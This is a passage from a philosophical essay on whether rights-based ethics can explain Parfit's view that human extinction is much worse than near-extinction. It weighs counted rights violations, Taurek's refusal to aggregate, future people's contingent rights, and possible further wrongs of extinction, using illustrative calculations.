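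The result then depends on how serious a failure to rescue is. If it counts for one tenth of a killing, letting an asteroid kill all 8.3 billion people would be as bad as a war that kills 830 million and leaves almost 7.5 billion alive. Someone who finds that absurd must either treat failures to rescue as nearly as serious as killings or accept that the deaths matter for some reason other than the rights violations.

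The second option seems to me a better reading of ordinary judgement, but it moves part of the ranking outside the theory of rights. A duty to keep humanity going might be what *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* calls an impersonal duty, one owed to no one. Governments that ignored the asteroid would then do a further wrong, in addition to wronging the people it killed.

### How far the objection succeeds

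The people who control the missiles may need no guidance beyond constraints. Starting a war that kills 99 percent of humanity would wrong every victim, and so would starting one that kills everyone. The attackers can know that they must start neither war without deciding which would be worse. To this extent the objection is right, and a defender of rights can decline to rank the two.

The government that must choose between preventing a war and building shelters is in a different position, because neither programme need violate anyone's rights. The constraints therefore don't favour one over the other. Nozick described a view on which we pursue a goal as well as we can without violating any constraint, though he did not commit himself to there being goals we must pursue. The goal could be to minimise rights violations or to secure Parfit's long future, and constraints are compatible with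 either. Even if an official is right that rights leave her free to fund whichever programme she likes, she has only one budget and still needs some view of which danger to reduce first.

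## What ranking comes from counting violations among the living?

On the counting view, the step from peace to near-extinction adds 8.217 billion killings, and the step from there to extinction adds 83 million, roughly the population of Germany. The second difference is small only compared with the first, which is 99 times as large.

### What the survivors suffer

The count so far leaves out what the war does to its survivors. The attackers burn and irradiate many of them and destroy their homes and food, which violates their rights even if all rights are negative. Bereavement is harder to classify, because killing a woman violates her right, but it is debatable whether it also violates a right of her husband's. The loss of hospitals and courts more clearly counts as a violation if people have a right to medical care, as Sen thinks they do.

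Let s be the seriousness of everything an average survivor suffers, as a fraction of the seriousness of a killing. If killing everyone scores 100, near-extinction now scores 99 + s. The second difference shrinks from 1 to 1 − s, because killing the last 83 million outright takes the place of these lesser violations rather than adding to them. The ratio of the first difference to the second rises to about 132 to 1 if s is a quarter, and to 199 to 1 if s is a half. At s = 1 the second difference disappears, and above 1 near-extinction would be the worse outcome. But survivors who would rather live with their injuries and losses than die have good reason to put s below 1.

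The timing of the deaths matters too. If the final strike comes a year after the others, the attackers injure and bereave the last 83 million people before killing them. Killing someone doesn't cancel an earlier injury, so extinction scores 100 + s and the second difference is 1 again. The ratio is then 99 + s to 1, hardly different from the original. The survivors' suffering makes the count less favourable to Parfit whether or not the final strike is delayed.

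### Taurek's refusal to add

This arithmetic assumes that one person's death can be added to another's. Taurek (1977) rejected that assumption in *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagined owning a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asked, "Worse for whom?" Each person's death is worse for that person, but nobody suffers five deaths. He likewise thought that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine.

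He does add up the value of objects. If he could save either five equally valuable objects from a fire or a sixth in another room, he would save the five, because together they are worth more to him. People matter to him because of what their losses mean to them. If he could save either five strangers or one, he would toss a coin to give each person an even chance, and he would do the same for fifty against one.

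Taurek would have the bystander from the previous section toss a coin to decide whether to save 8.217 billion people on one planet or 83 million on the other. He would say that we can't call either loss worse without saying for whom, not that the two losses are equal.

On a single planet, Taurek could agree that extinction is worse than near-extinction, because it is worse for 83 million people and better for nobody. However, he set aside choices between overlapping groups and admitted that it wasn't obvious how his view would handle them. He also can't say which of Parfit's differences is greater. For each person, the greater step is the one that kills them. For 99 people in 100, that would be the step from peace to near-extinction, but Taurek wouldn't let us decide by majority.

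He did allow numbers to matter when people have agreed that they should. If islanders buy a rescue ship together before anyone knows who will need it, they can all agree that it should save as many people as possible, because this gives each of them the best chance. Two planets could agree on the same rule if they had jointly paid for the bystander's transmitter before knowing which war each would face. The ratio of 99 to 1 would then matter as a comparison of each person's chances, as it did with complaints made before the war. It would not matter in this way if people already knew which planet faced which war.

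Six years before he published his comparison, Parfit replied to Taurek, who had argued that if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, a third party may save the man's arm too. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) asked whether some difference between the man and the third party could mean that only the third party must save the stranger. An obvious candidate is that the man would be giving up his own arm. In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen (2014) argues that ignoring numbers also leads to inconsistent choices.

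*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* presents a milder position, which reserves the coin toss for groups of nearly equal size. The value of giving everyone an equal chance may outweigh one extra life when choosing between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 people, but surely not when choosing between 8.217 billion and 83 million. Tossing a coin in that second choice is much harder to accept than in the drug case, and few people who care about rights would want their theory to require it.

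Even Taurek's position leaves room for Parfit's concern with art and science. *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (1988), which argues against him, describes him as contrasting losses *to* persons, which don't sum, with losses *of* persons, which we must not consider because people aren't objects. Taurek's own example of a loss that matters even if nobody suffers it is a broken arm on Michelangelo's Pietà. The end of science could be a loss of that kind, and would then make extinction worse without being a loss to any right-holder.

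### Adding only comparable claims

Many philosophers want to add some claims and not others. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, compares two cases. In the first, we can save either one person from death or many people from paralysis. The second is the same except that the many people face a mild headache. Someone who always adds claims will save the larger group in both cases if it is large enough, while someone who never adds them will save the person facing death. Supporters of limited aggregation think that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but that no number of headaches can.

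Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this into a rule. A person's claim to help is stronger the more the help would benefit them and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength. Mann (2026) defends a version of this approach in a doctoral thesis.

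All claims against being killed are equally strong, so they are all relevant and we can add them. Limited aggregation therefore gives the same ratio for the killings as the full count, 99 to 1. The two differ only over harms to the survivors, where limited aggregation would count permanent disability towards s but not headaches or small burns.

Bereavement is a borderline case. According to *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024), Voorhoeve's approach lets us exclude a lost finger because nobody may prefer saving their own finger to saving another person's life. Most of us think a parent may save their own child rather than a stranger, so by this test losing a child would probably count.

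Tomlin mainly objects that the rule is ambiguous. "The strongest competing claim" could mean the strongest claim in the whole situation or the strongest one on the opposing side. The two readings can give different results when only one group includes people facing death. They give the same result for the bystander's choice, because people on both planets face death.

Counting violations has another problem when extinction involves no killing, as in Schell's sterilized world. If sterilization is too minor to be relevant when weighed against a killing, preventing one murder takes priority over preventing the sterilization of everyone on Earth. It seems better to treat sterilization as relevant. If each one counted as a tenth of a killing, 8.3 billion sterilizations would be as bad as 830 million killings.

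Voorhoeve's rule is about whom to help, whereas Parfit asked which outcomes are worse and by how much. The philosopher Larry Temkin applies limited aggregation to outcomes, but Tomlin points out that this requires denying that "better than" is transitive, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Outcomes ranked this way don't fit on a single scale, and without one it is unclear what a ratio between two differences would mean. The problem doesn't arise if we count only the killings, because they are equally serious, but it could arise once we include the survivors' varied injuries.

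### Does the badness level off at 100 percent?

*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which people die, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres 2025) uses this distinction to classify views. On "equivalence views", extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad, for instance because people suffer and die. On "further-loss views", Being Extinct is also bad, because it rules out things such as future happiness or discoveries.

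The disagreement can be shown on a graph of a catastrophe's badness against the number of deaths. The line climbs steadily as more people die. On an equivalence view, it levels off when the last person dies. On a further-loss view, it jumps at that point by an amount that depends on how much the lost future is worth. The first difference is the line's height at 99 percent, and the second is the rise from there to the top. Parfit's ranking requires a jump almost as high as the whole climb before it, and "very much greater" requires one many times higher.

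A jump exactly at the last death would be odd. Da Silva (2015) notes in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* that people don't think the last person's death would be the worst in history. A further-loss theorist can agree, because the future is already lost once too few people remain to have children. On Rodriguez's estimates, the line should start to steepen when tens of thousands of people are left. This is still well within the last 1 percent, so moving the jump doesn't change which difference is greater.

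The counting view resembles an equivalence view but is narrower, because an equivalence theorist also counts deaths from an asteroid that nobody could have stopped. Scanlon's test of individual objections, known as contractualism, also leads to an equivalence view. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020) argues that a contractualist can object to extinction because it would cause existing people pain, death or psychological trauma, but not because it would prevent births or end civilization.

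Kellis and Torres test these views with two imaginary worlds. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion, and a catastrophe kills 10 billion in each, so humanity survives only in A. Equivalence theorists consider the two catastrophes equally bad, while further-loss theorists think B's is much worse. If the catastrophes are wars, the counting view implies that A's is slightly worse, because its billion survivors also suffer violations. If each survivor's violations count as a tenth of a killing, they add the equivalent of 100 million killings.

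### The case for accepting 99 to 1

A defender of rights may decide that the count is right and Parfit was wrong. Each of the last 83 million victims would lose a life, as each of the others did, and being among the last doesn't strengthen anyone's right. Parfit ranks saving the last 83 million people above saving the other 8.217 billion because of the future their survival could make possible. The 8.217 billion could fairly object to a government that built shelters instead of preventing the war, because it would be letting them die largely for the sake of people who may never exist.

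This defender can take extinction very seriously. A catastrophe that causes extinction kills everyone, so it ranks as the worst when population size is held fixed. Kellis and Torres are not convinced that Being Extinct is itself bad, yet they want health professionals to do more to prevent such catastrophes because billions of people would suffer and die. The defender also doesn't need a controversial claim about the value of lives that never begin.

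The problem arises when we compare populations of different sizes. If we count violations, a war that killed all 4.7 billion people alive in 1983 would have been no worse than a war today that killed as many and left 3.6 billion alive. That answer is defensible, since both wars have the same number of victims and each victim has the same complaint. But counting also implies that human extinction in 1983 would have been less bad than near-extinction now, and many people who could accept a ratio of 99 to 1 will reject that.

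### Could knowing that humanity is ending close the gap?

Torres, who mostly favours equivalence views, points out that extinction might cause suffering that other catastrophes don't. In ordinary disasters people can comfort one another with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. If they know it is the end, they may feel a despair that no survivor of a smaller catastrophe would. Living people feel this despair, so a theory of rights can count it if the attackers wrong the people they drive to it.

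If we ignore the survivors' other injuries and assume that everyone alive suffers this despair in extinction but not in near-extinction, even a modest amount per person makes a large difference, because 8.3 billion people suffer it.

| Despair per person, as a share of a killing | Second difference | First ÷ second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 1.9 |
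| 0.98 | 99 | 1 |

If each person's despair counts as a tenth of a killing, most of the gap disappears, but the despair would have to be about as serious for each person as being killed to reverse the ranking. The despair also gives extinction a stronger individual complaint than near-extinction, so the second difference is no longer zero even when only the strongest complaints are compared.

But these figures assume that everyone knows what is happening. If most victims die in the first hours and only the last 83 million live long enough to understand, each of them would have to suffer the equivalent of 98 killings to make the two differences equal. People in a nuclear war also couldn't tell whether it would leave survivors, so they might despair just as much in the war that spares 1 percent. Their despair would then add to the first difference but not to the second. If each person's despair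 counted as a tenth of a killing, the ratio would rise from 99 to 109.

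## Do the rights of people not yet born change the count?

The count so far includes only people who were alive when the war began. But suppose an attacker buries a bomb under a playground and sets it to explode in a hundred years. It will kill children whose parents haven't been born yet, and the attacker seems to violate the children's rights just as he would if they were playing there today. A rights theorist who counts these children might hope to also count the people whom extinction prevents from ever living.

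### Contingent rights

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that future people have rights against us now. He thought only beings that have interests, or will come to have them, can have rights. People may have a duty to look after the Taj Mahal, but they don't owe it to the building, because a building has no interests. We don't know who will be living here in five hundred years, but they will have an interest in fertile soil and fresh air, and we can already damage both. Feinberg compared them to shadowy figures in the distance. We may not know who they are or how many, but we still have a duty not to throw bombs at them.

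The rights of future people are contingent. People will have them if they come to exist, and the rights protect nobody who never exists. Similarly, the law lets a father leave property to an unborn child, but the child's claim lapses if it dies before birth. A child injured in the womb through someone's negligence can sue once it is born. Neither rule gives anyone a right to be born. Feinberg could find no interest that people who don't exist have in coming to exist, and he knew of no other basis for such a right, though he allowed that there might be one.

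Feinberg imagined a case in which everyone alive voluntarily agrees never to have children again, perhaps because the whole world has converted to an ascetic religion, and humanity dies out within a few decades. He called this "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy", but concluded that it "would violate no one's rights", because the people who might have complained never come to exist. Schell's sterilized world is different because the living never agreed to it.

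Contingent rights therefore let us count the children in the playground, but not the people whom extinction prevents from living. This makes the second difference smaller, because only near-extinction leaves descendants whom the attackers can still harm. If fallout from the war eventually kills 10 million people born after it, the number of killings in near-extinction rises from 8.217 to 8.227 billion, while the number in extinction stays at 8.3 billion. The ratio of the first difference to the second rises from 99 to about 113.

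### Descendants who owe their existence to the war

These later people are hard to count as victims of the war because they would never have lived without it. A war changes who meets whom and when they have children, and a child conceived a few months later would have been a different child. Parfit thought that even a change of economic policy would affect who is born. He suggested that after three centuries a community might contain nobody who would have been born under the other policy. So if a descendant struggles to farm poisoned land but has a life worth living, the war hasn't made her worse off than she would have been under peace.

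Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most of them think it shows that some common moral intuition is false. They most often reject the person-based intuition, which is roughly that what is bad must be bad for someone.

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considered whether rights could solve the problem. In his example, a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives him a bad start in life. One might object that she violates his right to a good start. But she couldn't have given him a better one, because any child she had later would have been somebody else. The objector could say instead that it is wrong to create a person with a right that nobody can fulfil. In reply, Parfit cited a letter to *The Times* from a man whose mother had been 14 when he was born. A politician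 had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and the man was angry at the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never lived. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit argued that such a man could waive his right, which would undermine the objection.

Parfit didn't think this answered every complaint. If we use up resources and leave later people with fewer opportunities than others have, some of them may refuse to waive their rights. But suppose the later people are still much better off than we are, though not as well off as other people would have been if we had conserved more. Parfit thought no plausible theory gives them a right to an even better life. He believed there is still a moral reason to conserve, so it must come from something other than rights.

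James Woodward replied in 1986 that an act can wrong people without making them worse off. In Woodward's main example, as described by Magnusson (2019) in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black, and the flight he wanted to take crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still violated his right not to suffer discrimination. Similarly, a child might have a right to be born into decent conditions, and his parents might violate it even though he would otherwise not exist. Magnusson defends a modest version of this right, covering basic needs such as food, shelter, health and adequate parental care.

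Parfit's point about waiving rights also looks weaker in Smith's case, since Smith can be glad that he missed the flight and still sue the airline. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, argue that being glad afterwards is not the same as consenting, and shows at most that the victim is better off existing, given that somebody has wronged him. They draw a comparison with negligence law, under which someone who pollutes drinking water is liable to the people the water injures, whether or not those people existed when it was polluted.

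Woodward defends a right to decent conditions for any child who is born. Even if he is correct, this is not a right to exist. People who have no children never violate it, so Feinberg's compact doesn't violate it either.

If this reply succeeds, it worsens the problem that Parfit's comparison raises. Suppose the 83 million survivors have descendants who live 40 years on average and never grow in number, so that about 2 million children are born each year. About 10 billion children would then be born over the 5,000 years that Jehn estimated for rebuilding a modern economy. If they all grow up below the threshold of decency, and the attackers wrong each of them a hundredth as seriously as a killing would, this adds the equivalent of about 104 million killings to near-extinction. Extinction adds only 83 million, so it would be the less bad of the two. A defender of the right could fairly object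 that a threshold is too high if most children in history fell below it. But a lower threshold would only shrink the effect, and no threshold would add to the count against extinction.

### Do people who never live matter for their own sakes?

McMahan now looks for the missing reason in what the unborn would lose. He defends this view in a 2024 paper, which Roberts sets out and criticises in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025). Both papers use a case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill gives everyone alive the best life they could have but makes them infertile, so they are the last generation. In Roberts's version, each living person has a wellbeing of 10 with the pill and 8 without it. If enough of them refused the pill, many future people would also have a wellbeing of 10.

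McMahan thinks taking the pill makes things worse. Since taking it is better for everyone alive, the explanation must refer to the people who could have had good lives but will never exist. On his view, these people matter for their own sakes and not only because their happiness would add to a total. They matter whether or not they ever exist, and coming to exist with a good life benefits them.

Roberts agrees that these people matter in this way and that a good life would benefit them, but she denies that this is enough to explain why extinction would be bad. McMahan also needs to show that a person's loss counts against an outcome even if that person never exists in it. Roberts rejects this with her "loss distinction thesis", under which a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it does or will exist there. If everyone takes the pill, the people who lose a future life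 never exist, so their losses don't count against that outcome. Everyone who does exist has the best life available to them, so taking the pill doesn't make the outcome worse.

McMahan resists this by comparing a happy child with a miserable one. Nearly everyone agrees that creating a child who will only suffer is bad for that child's sake, so it seems to follow that creating a happy child is good for that child's sake. Roberts replies that the miserable child's loss counts because he exists in the outcome where he suffers it, whereas a happy child who is never created doesn't exist in the outcome where she loses out. This shows that the two judgements are consistent but doesn't prove the thesis, and Roberts claims only that McMahan can't assume it is false.

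His second argument concerns a distant planet that we could settle with a vast number of people. Nearly all of them would be happy, but a small minority would certainly have lives not worth living. If misery counts against settling the planet and happiness doesn't count in favor, we must leave it empty, which seems wrong. Roberts agrees that settling it is permissible, because each possible settler has a very good chance of a good life, and a parent may take a gamble with similar odds for the sake of a child. But she thinks the world with the settlers, including the miserable ones, is worse than the world in which the planet stays empty.

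This concession matters for Parfit's comparison because the Earth's future will also contain a minority of miserable people. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival would be worse than its extinction, at least in this respect. Some philosophers resist such conclusions while keeping the Procreation Asymmetry, the different treatment of happy and miserable children. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws on an earlier paper arguing that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children.

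McMahan's own view also faces a difficulty. He wrote in *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* that most of us believe we aren't obliged to have children just because their lives would be worth living. Roberts quotes the dilemma that ends his 2024 paper. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction will be weaker than many people think. But if it is strong, people will have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

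The first half of the dilemma is less of a problem if the future is long. Even if each future life counts for only a thousandth of a death, Sagan's 500 trillion people still outweigh everyone alive today about 60 times over. But the same weight awkwardly implies that a 1 percent rise in the world's yearly births would do as much good as saving more than 1,300 lives, and that a thousand extra births would make up for letting one child die. Roberts doubts that any number of new lives can compensate an existing child. Someone who agrees with her must set the weight at zero, which removes the argument from future lives.

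Even if McMahan is right that we have a reason to create happy people, this doesn't give rights theorists what they need, because a reason to create people is not a claim that those people hold against us. If it were, a couple who decided against a third child would wrong somebody who will never exist.

### When later murders outnumber the dead

The counting view covers the rights of people alive now. The natural way to extend it to the children in the playground is to count all violations at any time, no matter who commits them. This count would also include killings in peacetime. *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021*, a press release from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports an average of around 440,000 homicides a year for 2019 to 2021. UNODC (2023) puts the usual annual range over two decades at 400,000 to 450,000. The UN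 Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 5.1 per 100,000 people for 2024, or about 423,000 a year with today's population. Using that lower figure would lengthen the periods below by about 4 percent.

If humanity survived at today's size, with 440,000 murders a year, the total would pass 83 million in about 190 years. That is how many more people are killed in a war that kills everyone than in one that kills 99 percent. After about 19,000 years the total would pass 8.3 billion, so peace would have led to more killings than a war that kills everyone.

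However, murders among the survivors of near-extinction would take much longer than 190 years to pass 83 million. With 1 percent of today's population and the same murder rate, there would be about 4,400 murders a year at first. The total would pass 83 million after about 3,000 years if the population grew by 0.1 percent a year until it reached 8.3 billion, or after about 19,000 years if it never grew. The table gives total killings in billions, assuming that the murder rate never changes and the population under peace stays at 8.3 billion.

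| Years after the war | Peace | Near-extinction, no regrowth | Near-extinction, slow regrowth | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.217 | 8.217 | 8.3 |
| 3,000 | 1.3 | 8.230 | 8.301 | 8.3 |
| 18,900 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 8.3 |
| 100,000 | 44 | 8.7 | 50.6 | 8.3 |

In the long run, extinction has the fewest killings. Without regrowth, the totals for peace, near-extinction and extinction (the table's second, third and last columns) all meet after about 19,000 years, because the number of murders is proportional to the population. After that the usual order is reversed, with extinction best, near-extinction next and peace worst. With regrowth, near-extinction remains the worst of the three permanently, with about 6.6 billion more killings than peace. Over Sagan's ten million years, peace would bring about 4.4 trillion murders, some 530 times the death toll of a war that kills everyone.

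These results hold only if people keep murdering one another at about the present rate, which fell by 14 percent between 2015 and 2024. If the yearly number of murders halved every century, future murders would total about 63 million, and extinction would never overtake near-extinction. But that total covers only murder, and assaults, thefts and later wars would raise it, perhaps by a great deal. It is also strange that the badness of human extinction should depend on a forecast of crime.

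Feinberg's compact, in which everyone agrees to have no more children, violates nobody's rights and ends all murder once the last generation has died. It would soon lead to fewer rights violations than peace, so a count over all time ranks what Feinberg called a tragedy as the better outcome.

R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) made a similar objection much earlier to another theory, Karl Popper's proposal that we should aim at the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People would suffer at least a little if they lived on, so Popper's principle would require the ruler to use the weapon. Smart thought this plainly wicked. Simon Knutsson traces the argument back to Ingemar Hedenius, who used it in Swedish in 1955 against his own moral theory.

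Smart's "benevolent world-exploder", who wants to minimise suffering, can justify killing everyone more easily than an attacker who wants to minimise rights violations. A painless death causes no suffering, but it is still a killing, so the attacker starts with 8.3 billion violations and needs about 19,000 years of prevented murders to offset them. Both theories go wrong because they count the bad events in the future but not the good ones, so a long enough future always comes out worse than none. Smart noted that ordinary utilitarians avoid this by counting happiness. In a footnote, he also wondered whether it might be wrong to deprive the unborn of conscious experience, but he found the metaphysics of this intuition odd.

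### Can a rights theorist avoid the reversal?

Someone who treats rights as constraints on what people may do, rather than as a total of violations to minimise, can say that nobody may use Smart's weapon. The murders it would prevent are other people's crimes, and preventing them doesn't justify committing this one. This is a good answer to the world-exploder, but it doesn't apply to the compact, because everyone who joins the compact acts within their rights. Constraints block the reversal only because they don't rank the outcomes, so they give no reason to think the end of humanity by agreement worse than peace, or even bad.

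We could instead count only the wrongs that the attackers commit, including wrongs to people born later. This count would still include the bomb in the playground but not murders in later centuries. Apart from the victims of fallout, the ratio returns to 99 to 1. This is a sensible way to compare crimes but harder to defend as a way to compare outcomes. The bystander who can prevent a war on one of two planets would have to care about every killing in that war but ignore equally serious killings a century later.

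One could also look at the share of people who are murdered instead of the number. At today's rate, a person who would otherwise live 75 years has about a 0.4 percent chance of being murdered. In an extinction war, the share is 100 percent of everyone who lives from now on. After near-extinction, 500 trillion later lives would bring it back down to almost exactly 0.4 percent. The difference between near-extinction and extinction is then enormous, as Parfit wanted, but the difference between peace and near-extinction nearly vanishes. Few defenders of rights could accept that enough later births would make the killing of 8.217 billion people count for almost nothing.

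Roberts's answer to the distant planet suggests a more modest reply. If each future person has a 99.6 percent chance of never being murdered, then life is worth the risk for nearly all of them, and we may let humanity continue even though trillions of murders will follow. But this shows only that letting humanity survive is permissible. Parfit asked which outcomes are worse, and survival is still the worse outcome on this reply.

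Sen's proposal to count the fulfilment of rights among our goals can give future lives positive value, if every person whom nobody kills adds something to the value of an outcome. At today's murder rate, there are about 250 such people for each victim, so the future is good on balance if each fulfilled right adds more than 1/250 of the value that a killing subtracts. If it adds a hundredth, the average future life adds about 0.006 of that value after subtracting the murders, and Sagan's 500 trillion lives add about 3 trillion times that value. The difference between 99 percent death and extinction is then greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent death whenever the chance of recovery exceeds about 0.501.

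This future-weighted view restores Parfit's ranking by treating future lives as good as long as nobody kills the people who live them. It gives a future life a value of 0.006, compared with 1 in the simplest future-weighted view.

Rights alone probably couldn't justify even that small value. If Tom promised to return Maria's car by Friday, he ought to do so, but he has no reason to borrow more cars so that he can return those on time too. As far as promises go, keeping one is no better than never having made it. If the right not to be killed works in the same way, people who live safely to old age add nothing to the value of an outcome, while every murder makes it worse, and the reversal returns. To avoid it, a theorist has to explain why it is good that there are people whose rights others respect. The obvious explanation is that it is good for people to live and flourish, but that is a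 reason to regret extinction that doesn't depend on rights.

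## How large would a further wrong in extinction have to be?

A defender of rights who cannot appeal to the unborn can still say that killing everyone involves a wrong that killing 99 percent does not. Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. Killing people in a way that leaves no survivors might then be a further wrong, in addition to each killing.

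Call this further wrong X and measure it in killings, so that an X of 1,000 is as serious as a thousand of them. If we leave out the survivors' injuries:

- First difference: 0.99N
- Second difference: 0.01N + X

The second is greater only when X exceeds 0.98N, which is about 8.1 billion killings today.

Extinction is worse than its extra deaths alone if X, the further wrong, is anything above zero. Parfit's claim that the second difference exceeds the first is stronger, because it requires X to be more serious than killing 98 percent of humanity.

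| Further wrong (X), in killings | Second difference, in killings | First ÷ second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 million | 99 |
| 83 million | 166 million | 49.5 |
| 1 billion | 1.083 billion | 7.6 |
| 8.134 billion | 8.217 billion | 1 |
| 82.1 billion | 82.2 billion | 0.1 |

If the further wrong, X, were as bad as a billion killings, it would be enormous, but the first difference would still be more than seven times the second. If "very much greater" means that the second difference is ten times the first, X must be as bad as about 82 billion killings, or ten for every person alive.

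The threshold also rises with the population. In 1983, when 4.7 billion people were alive, it was 4.6 billion killings. If X were always equal to 6 billion killings, Parfit's ranking would have been right when he wrote but would be wrong now. A wrong to each living person grows as the population does, but it is less clear why a wrong to humanity as a whole, or to people long dead, should grow too.

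Philosophers who agree about the unborn can still disagree about X. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to both Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) and Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) for denying that extinction is wrong because it prevents good lives. For Finneron-Burns, a contractualist, X could be at most the trauma that extinction causes and near-extinction doesn't. Frick thinks we should try to sustain humanity because humanity itself has final value, meaning value for its own sake. This gives a further reason why extinction is bad, but doesn't establish how much worse it makes extinction.

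### Four candidates for the further wrong

The victim of the further wrong might be humanity as a group. Judges at the ICTY, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, described humanity as a victim of crimes against humanity in a case about killings around Srebrenica in 1995. But nearly all of humanity survived those crimes, so humanity can be wronged in this way without going extinct. If the wrong grows in proportion to the share of people killed, 99 percent of it belongs to the first difference, and the ratio between the two differences stays at 99 to 1 however serious the wrong is. To support Parfit, the wrong would have to arise almost entirely with the last 1 percent of deaths, which is possible if the group is wronged by its ending. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a few survivors who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population, and suggests that humanity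 would already be over. If groups can hold rights, this wrong is still a matter of rights. But nothing about a group's right determines how much it weighs, and this one would have to weigh almost as much as all the members' rights to life combined.

Another possible victim is past generations. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong the forebears who made sacrifices for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. A war that kills 99 percent would also wrong them, since it destroys much of what they worked for. The wrong of extinction might be large because there are so many forebears. If 100 billion people lived before us and extinction wrongs them all equally, it would have to wrong each of them about a twelfth as much as a killing wrongs its victim. But a man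 who drops out of the college that his late grandmother scrubbed floors to pay for hardly wrongs her that much, and it is debatable whether he wrongs her at all. Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is ambiguous what realising the benefits of a sacrifice means, and that the argument assumes without support that people benefit from coming to exist. If the dead do have claims on us, this is a wrong to right-holders. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops the related thought that extinction would leave important business unfinished, which could be unfortunate without wronging anybody.

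The last people alive have the clearest claims. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon 2017) describes a thought experiment by Samuel Scheffler in which people know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their own deaths. Scheffler thinks they would lose interest in much of what they do, from cancer research to everyday pleasures. Survivors of near-extinction can still expect successors, so this wrong is largely confined to extinction. But its size is limited in the same way as the despair of knowing that humanity is ending. If only the last 83 million people live to face the end, X is far below the threshold unless losing all hope of successors is many times worse for each of them than being killed.

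Finally, we may have a duty to keep humanity going that we owe to nobody. Frick's view supports a duty of this kind. We fail in it only when humanity ends, or when too few people remain to carry on, so it belongs to the second difference. Because the duty isn't made up of people's complaints, a limit on the size of each complaint doesn't limit how wrong it is to fail in it. For the same reason, we can't use people's claims to show that failing in it is as bad as 8 billion killings rather than 8,000. McKinnon doubts that final value is easy to defend at all, and suggests that an appeal to aesthetic value may be the best option. Even if we have this duty, it is not a matter of rights, because nobody has a claim that we fulfil it.

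Such a duty also requires some people to have children, even though no child has a right to be born. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones, rather than to the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can preserve without building more sphinxes.

### Parfit's thousand-year lives

All four candidates are easier to judge in a case where nobody is killed. Parfit (2017) describes one in his unfinished essay *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. "Suppose we discover how we could live for a thousand years," he wrote, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die.

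This resembles Feinberg's compact, except that the people who end humanity gain something very large. If they numbered as many as today's population, they would together have as many years of life as 83 billion people who live to 100. That is more people than Geruso and Spears's 30 billion future births, but Sagan's 500 trillion future people would have about 6,000 times as many years.

Parfit expected humanity to achieve a great deal over the next million or billion years. He thought that choosing the long lives over humanity's survival would probably make things "very much worse" and would be wrong. He therefore had to reject the principle that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one. In its place he proposed the Wide Principle, on which an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have benefited people, even if they are different people.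 Like McMahan, he held that coming to exist with a good life benefits someone. On this view, the long lives are good for the people who choose them, but humanity's survival would be very much better for very many others.

This case poses a problem for a rights theorist who has put X above 8.1 billion killings. If X is also present here, everyone's free choice of a long life is a graver wrong than killing 98 percent of humanity. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, that wrong comes to about 0.98 of a killing each, so a woman who takes the treatment and has no children would do something nearly as serious as murder.

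Someone with a future-weighted view faces a milder version of this problem. They may have to say that the outcome is worse than one in which a war kills 98 percent of people and the survivors recover. But they can say this without calling the people who bring it about worse than mass killers, just as an honest mistake can kill more people than a murder. A theorist who introduced X as a *wrong* can't separate the badness of the outcome from the wrongness of the act in this way, because X measures how seriously people act wrongly.

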